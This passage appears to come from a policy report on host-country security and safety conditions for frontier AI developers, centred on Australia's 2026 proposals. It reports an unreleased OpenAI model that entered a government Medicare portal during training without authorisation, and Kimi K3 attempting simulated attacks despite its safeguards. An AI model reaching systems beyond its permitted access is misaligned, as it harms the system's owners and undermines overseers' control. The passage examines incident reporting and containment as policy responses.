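The companies and the White House sometimes want different things. After industry executives called for pauses in AI development, Trump dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as "a HOAX", according to Republic World's *Trump 'Not Happy' with Google's Finland AI Plan*. An American developer might therefore voluntarily promise a host country something that the country could not require by law without a quarrel with Washington, but the developer could withdraw the promise whenever it became expensive.

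### Dependence as a security risk

There is also a security argument for conditions on companies from friendly countries. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems, and Woodward and Rogoyski call all other countries "dependent states". If hospitals and power companies come to rely on frontier models to defend their networks, another government could weaken those defences with a measure like the June 2026 export order, even if it acted for unrelated reasons.

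Attacks are becoming cheap. In March 2026 the NCSC reported that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company, up from almost none of it 18 months earlier, and that a full attempt cost about £65. Woodward and Rogoyski concede that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, such as default passwords and out-of-date software. For now, a country can do more for its security by fixing those failings than by obtaining access to the newest model, though this may change as models improve.

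Few countries could end their dependence by training their own frontier models, because the cost of training one grows two to three and a half times a year. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that countries instead negotiate guaranteed access, run models on computers they control, share resources with their neighbours and keep open-weight models in reserve.

Open-weight models show how this aim can conflict with safety. The US government can't switch off a copy of Kimi K3 that a hospital runs on its own machines, but nobody can recall that copy if it proves dangerous. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network where a complete break-in takes 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, which the testers ran without their usual outer safeguards. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, and its own safeguards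 did not stop it from trying.

Dependence also makes a host government more cautious about imposing rules. A government that fears losing an American model may prefer a guarantee of continued service over a right to delay releases.

Woodward and Rogoyski do identify one kind of protection that serves both aims. They attribute much of the near-term danger to how people deploy and contain models, and any organisation can improve containment on its own computers. A host could require hospitals and banks to limit what an AI agent can reach, record what it does and have a way to shut it down. These duties would apply to a model's local users, so Washington would have less reason to object than if the host regulated the developer.

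### Whether the coalition would hold

If a Chinese company wanted to run a frontier model in the host country, most of the groups that campaigned successfully against Huawei would probably support safety tests as a further restriction. They might lose interest once the company had left, even though people in the country could still download its models. A safety official who relied on these groups would get tests when the company was likely to be excluded anyway, but much less help with models that had no local owner to exclude.

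If the developer were American, the coalition would lose Washington, which pressed hardest for action against Huawei and could use sanctions to change the facts ministers had to consider. MPs who supported a ban to protect the alliance with the United States could oppose a safety rule for the same reason. The intelligence agencies would probably still want tests for hacking and weapons, but ministers did not simply follow their advice on Huawei and might not do so here. The groups most likely to replace Washington, such as researchers and consumer organisations, cannot offer ministers intelligence or threaten them with tariffs.

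Attacks at home could win new supporters for such conditions. According to ASPI, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that AI had enabled the cyberattack on the benefits system in November 2026. He also said that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. A voter who cannot claim a pension has reason to want safer models, whoever made them. MPs could then support safety duties as protection against criminals as well as foreign states, without having to accuse an ally of hostile intentions.

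Such a coalition would care mostly about hacking. It would also have to withstand American pressure, which may ease but is unlikely to disappear soon. Democrats won control of Congress in the November midterms, and many had promised to clamp down on data centres, but Trump can still threaten allies with tariffs and chip restrictions until he leaves office in January 2029.

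## Australia's 2026 proposals for security and safety conditions

Australia is a middle-sized ally of the United States, and its government wants American developers to train models on Australian soil. In July 2026, ministers promised rules about electricity, water and copyright. They then learned that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health portal, and by November they were promising a regulator for frontier models. The case is relevant to whether a breach of a host government's systems can win support for safety conditions when the company comes from a friendly country.

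### Plans made before the news broke

Calls for a safety law predate the incident. In November 2024, a Senate committee recommended dedicated legislation on high-risk uses of AI, with general-purpose models listed among those uses (Parliament of Australia, *Final report*, 2024). Members from the Coalition, the opposition alliance of the Liberal and National parties, dissented. In their *Dissenting report*, McGrath and Reynolds wanted any AI policy to protect cyber security and national security without limiting AI's opportunities.

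The following year, 64 experts assessed five threats from AI, and the vast majority found existing law inadequate for all five. They gave top priority to models that give people dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. These results come from EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), a press release that also argued for regulation.

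The government was still leaning against new rules. It had committed in its National AI Plan to using existing laws, according to *Harnessing data and digital technology*, an official inquiry report that recommended AI-specific rules only as a last resort.

In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and two ministers responsible for industry and technology, Ayres and Charlton, changed course. In *AI in Australia's interests*, they promised a set of Australian Standards for AI. Large data centres would have to underwrite their own new power supply, pay their full connection costs, cut their demand when the grid needed it and use water efficiently. The ministers mentioned safety only once among the requirements for companies, and left consumer safety for a later statement. They also set up an Office of AI in the prime minister's department and expected Parliament to pass the standards early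 in 2027.

PM&C's September consultation paper separates requirements for large data centres from conditions for AI training. The first heading under the training conditions is "Australia's security and safety will benefit from AI training", which presents safety at least partly as a benefit of hosting developers. The other headings cover local skills and research, support for writers, musicians and journalists, and faster approvals.

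Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported that security agencies had urged the government to let companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train models in Australia so that it could gain "access and influence" over leading systems. Such influence is hard to measure, and a developer may pay less attention to the host country once its data centre is running.

### The Medicare portal

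On 18 June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model obtained non-public statistics from a portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that operates Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The portal held totals, not individual medical records, and ministers said the model had not accessed any personal data, according to 24-ore's *Australia forcon mbikëqyrjen e inteligjencës artificiale pas shkeljes së faqes qeveritare*, relaying a Reuters report. The portal will not reopen.

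OpenAI found the breach on 11 August while reviewing what its models had done in training. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that on 10 September the company emailed a public address that researchers use to report security flaws and that staff check once a day. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), an intelligence agency that also defends government networks, learned of the breach on 15 September.

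The email came 84 days after the breach. OpenAI was unaware of the problem for the first 54 days and knew about it for the other 30. If a law had required a report within 48 hours of discovery, the government would have heard 28 days sooner. To avoid the 54-day delay before discovery, OpenAI would have had to monitor its model more closely. The government was responsible for the five days between the email and the alert to the ASD. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays in Canberra.

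The government's own defences had not flagged the breach. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that it might never have been discovered without the company's email.

On 24 September the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet began a rapid review. Its *Terms of Reference* required officials to assess whether existing law was fit for an AI-driven incident, including whether current offences and penalties were sufficient. They were to work with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Australian Signals Directorate, Services Australia and the Australian AI Safety Institute, so the review involved both intelligence officers and safety testers.

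### What the companies told Parliament

Kwon flew from the United States to appear before Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he opened with an apology. He said the company had held back because it wanted more facts, and had learned that it was better to tell people early with partial information. He said OpenAI now monitored models in real time during testing, with an alarm for unexpected internet use, and that this had allowed it to tell the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours.

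By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents involving its agents. Information Age reports that it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of records for other incidents. A regulator that wanted to check this work independently would also need a great deal of computing power.

OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome a law requiring developers to report such incidents. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had been trying to invent a standard for disclosure and that a law could provide one. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said his company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems and would report any "within a matter of days, or sooner".

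The companies had good reason to support the rules. LBC's *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* reports that both were waiting for clearance for large data centres in Australia. Their support still helps ministers, because it makes it harder for either company to claim later that reporting is unworkable.

Other developers plan to build those data centres, and OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to be the main customers. A condition under Australia's foreign investment law would therefore bind the investor in the site, and the AI company might have no direct obligation to the government.

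Both companies also said in written submissions that Australia would need to change its copyright law to encourage local training. Organisations representing rights holders replied that the existing law was good enough and that the government should enforce it.

### The committee's letter

On 12 October the committee sent Albanese its early advice in a letter signed by its Labor chair, Jo Briskey, and its Liberal deputy chair, Jonno Duniam. According to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, which relays an ABC News report, the committee wanted independent experts to examine leading developers from inside their systems. Developers that deploy models and agents in Australia would have to track incidents and report them by clear deadlines. Companies that train frontier models in the country would have to give the ASD early access to new ones.

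The committee also called for monitoring of the risk that AI could help make biological weapons, and for an immediate review of how well the government protects its own sensitive data. The review would cost the companies nothing but would address a weakness that the June incident exposed.

The two signatures show how far the politics had moved since the Coalition's dissent in 2024. Duniam gave a reason that a security-minded conservative could accept, warning that Australia had little time left to pursue AI sovereignty on its own terms before big technology companies or foreign powers dictated them. But Briskey said that some members disagreed with the overall approach, though all had accepted the letter. Members can agree to a letter of advice more easily than they can vote for a bill that sets fines.

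David Pocock, an independent senator on the committee, made a more serious complaint. Before the letter went out, a senior adviser in the prime minister's office had suggested changes to a draft and written "fine" beside some passages, according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026). Briskey and Duniam insisted that the committee was working independently. Ministers later described their own plans as aligned with the committee's advice, but this is weaker evidence of independent agreement if the prime minister's office had commented on the advice first.

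### The announcement of 10 November

On 10 November Albanese and three senior ministers announced that they would legislate six duties for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. As Piper Alderman lists them, a company would have to:

- maintain security controls during development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from its models;
- allow independent evaluation of its models;
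- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations. The law firm matched each duty to a recommendation in the committee's letter.

The government also published the rapid review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, but many commit it to very little. The reviewers advised it only to "consider" a mandatory, time-bound duty to report incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post that quotes the text. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations create no new duty and set no start date. Ministers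 went further than the reviewers by promising to make incident reporting compulsory.

The reviewers also asked officials to explore a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if it was responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Computer crime laws usually require that somebody meant to break in, which is hard to prove when an agent acted without instructions. Under the proposed offence, prosecutors could focus on the developer's precautions. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, argued that the people who run AI companies should be criminally liable because the companies are too rich for fines to hurt.

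The government kept the review's findings secret, and Albanese suggested it did so for national security. Some secrecy makes sense for a report on weaknesses in government computers, but it means outsiders cannot tell whether the 18 recommendations follow from what the reviewers found. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister and defence minister, said the report showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections", which is hard to reconcile with Kwon's admission that the breach might have gone unnoticed.

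### What each condition is meant to do

The committee's final report, published in late November, made 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) describes how the committee filled in some of the detail missing from the government's announcement. The table combines the proposals and sorts them by the harm they are meant to prevent.

| Proposed condition | Kind | When it would apply | Who proposed it |
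|---|---|---|---|
| Early access to new models for the ASD | Security | When a company trains frontier models in Australia | Committee |
| Stronger safeguards on foreign access to data and transfers abroad | Security | Undecided; the committee asked for a review | Committee |
| Security controls during development and deployment | Both | When a company operates in Australia | Government and committee |
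| Management of serious risks from models | Safety | When a company operates in Australia | Government and committee |
| Independent evaluation | Safety | When a company operates in Australia | Government and committee |
| Evaluators embedded in the company | Safety | When a company operates in Australia, with another route for those that train abroad | Committee |
| Rapid incident reports | Safety | When a company operates in Australia | Government and committee |
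| Published safety and security frameworks | Safety | When a company operates in Australia | Government and committee |
| Compliance with updated standards | Both | When a company operates in Australia | Government and committee |
| A "failure to prevent" offence | Safety | When a company's model does harm; its reach abroad is undecided | Rapid review, as an option |
| A licence for AI infrastructure | Mostly neither; it covers power, water and location | When a company runs a large data centre | Committee |
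| Accountability for training data | Neither; it protects copyright | When a company trains models in Australia | Committee |

Early access for the ASD is an unusual security condition because it would apply to American companies that nobody suspects of working for a hostile state. The agency could use the time to find and repair Australian systems that a new model can break into. It might also want a head start for its own operations, and the public could not tell which use came first. The access would do little for safety unless the agency told the regulator about dangerous model behaviour and the regulator could act on it.

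Security controls count as both security and safety conditions because they guard a model's weights and can also keep an agent inside its test environment. Containing the agent would have mattered more in June.

The committee's embedded evaluators may be as hard to recruit as Britain's inspectors at Huawei were. Information Age reports that the Australian Computer Society asked where the testers would come from and how anyone would know they were competent. The committee recommended more money for the AI Safety Institute, but that would help only if qualified people were willing to work there.

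### Training in Australia and selling to Australians

If the company in the 100-megawatt example trained its next model at the site, the ASD would get early access to the model, and the company would have to account for the model's training data. If the company trained the model abroad and used the site only to answer customers' prompts, neither condition would apply, but the six duties still would. Most of the safety conditions therefore do not depend on hosting.

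The committee suggested that developers that train offshore meet the same requirements through the network of AI safety institutes and related organisations. An American company could presumably show Australia an evaluation by the British institute or its American counterpart. This would save the company from duplicating tests and Australia from paying to post evaluators to California.

But the arrangement would make Australia dependent on testing it does not control. The American centre examines models by voluntary agreement and has stopped publishing its research. If the centre would not share its results, Australian officials would have only the developer's word that the model had been tested. They could reasonably accept another institute's work if they can see the results, know which version it tested and can ask for more tests.

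The trigger for incident reports needs careful drafting too. The committee's letter referred to developers that deploy models and agents in Australia, but the OpenAI model that entered the Medicare portal had not been deployed anywhere. The government's wording is broader and would cover OpenAI, which operates in Australia, but it is still unclear whether the duty would include models in training. Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the June incident would have broken the proposed law. A developer with no business in Australia might not have to report at all, even if its agent entered an Australian system.

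### What is still undecided

The government has not yet decided whether to define frontier companies by compute, capability, revenue or some combination. It also has not said what counts as a serious risk or a reportable incident, or what "rapidly" means.

Lawmakers have yet to decide how large the penalties would be, whether directors would be personally liable, and how far to protect companies that report their own failures. The committee first proposed limits on the use of information that companies disclose voluntarily, and in its final report extended the proposal to information they must provide. Regulators could not use this information to penalise the company but could still investigate independently.

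This protection would encourage prompt reports, but it could make penalties rare. In June nobody outside OpenAI had noticed the breach, and nearly all the evidence was on the company's computers. A regulator that could not use the company's report would have had trouble building a case. One compromise would be to protect the report while letting the regulator demand the underlying records and punish any company that reports late.

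The committee wants a licence to enforce standards for large data centres, but it has not settled who would need one, who would issue it or how it would fit with state and local planning. It also suggested that the government consider requiring major projects to reserve computing power for public use. In *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom*, the Australian Academy of Science welcomes this idea but criticises the committee for offering no concrete way to deliver it. The academy would prefer a levy of 2.5% of revenue on AI companies and data centre operators to pay for public computing.

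Pocock also dissented from the final report. He wanted AI companies to seek permission before training on creative work, and copyright law to stay unchanged for three years. If ministers put everything into one bill, the copyright dispute could delay safety duties such as incident reporting.

The timetable has slipped a little. In September Charlton wanted to introduce bills before the end of 2026 and pass them early in 2027. By November the government was promising only further details by the end of the year and a bill in 2027. By 2 December there was no sign of a bill or of a formal response to the committee's final report.

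### What security law and security agencies contributed

Existing security law played little visible part. The Australian Federal Police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. The agent had broken no current law, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, though this is an aggregator's summary and so a weak source. Ministers chose to write new legislation for the six duties rather than impose them through investment screening or the critical infrastructure law.

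Security agencies contributed more. They helped run the rapid review, and they wanted access to leading models, which matches the committee's proposal for the ASD. The ministers for defence and home affairs supported the November announcement, which probably made the duties look less like red tape. But the government gave enforcement to a new regulator and evaluation to the AI Safety Institute, so the security agencies would advise on safety conditions but not control them.

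The incident seems to have had the greatest effect. In *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, White describes the new duties as the government's response to it. Ministers mentioned neither a frontier regulator nor incident reports in their July statement, but promised both four months later.

It added to existing demand, though. Experts and a Senate committee had asked for similar laws earlier, and the public was already uneasy about AI. In an August survey by JWS Research, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity, while 28% were conflicted and 10% unsure. Albanese did not reveal the breaches until late September, so they could not have influenced the answers. But the survey asked about AI in general, and people who think AI is risky may still disagree about what the government should do.

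The developer's nationality probably influenced the kind of rule ministers chose. If the agent had belonged to a Chinese company, they could have excluded the company, as Britain did with Huawei. They did not want to exclude OpenAI, whose investment they were trying to attract, and they had no foreign government to blame. A duty on every frontier developer let them respond to the breach without accusing an ally.
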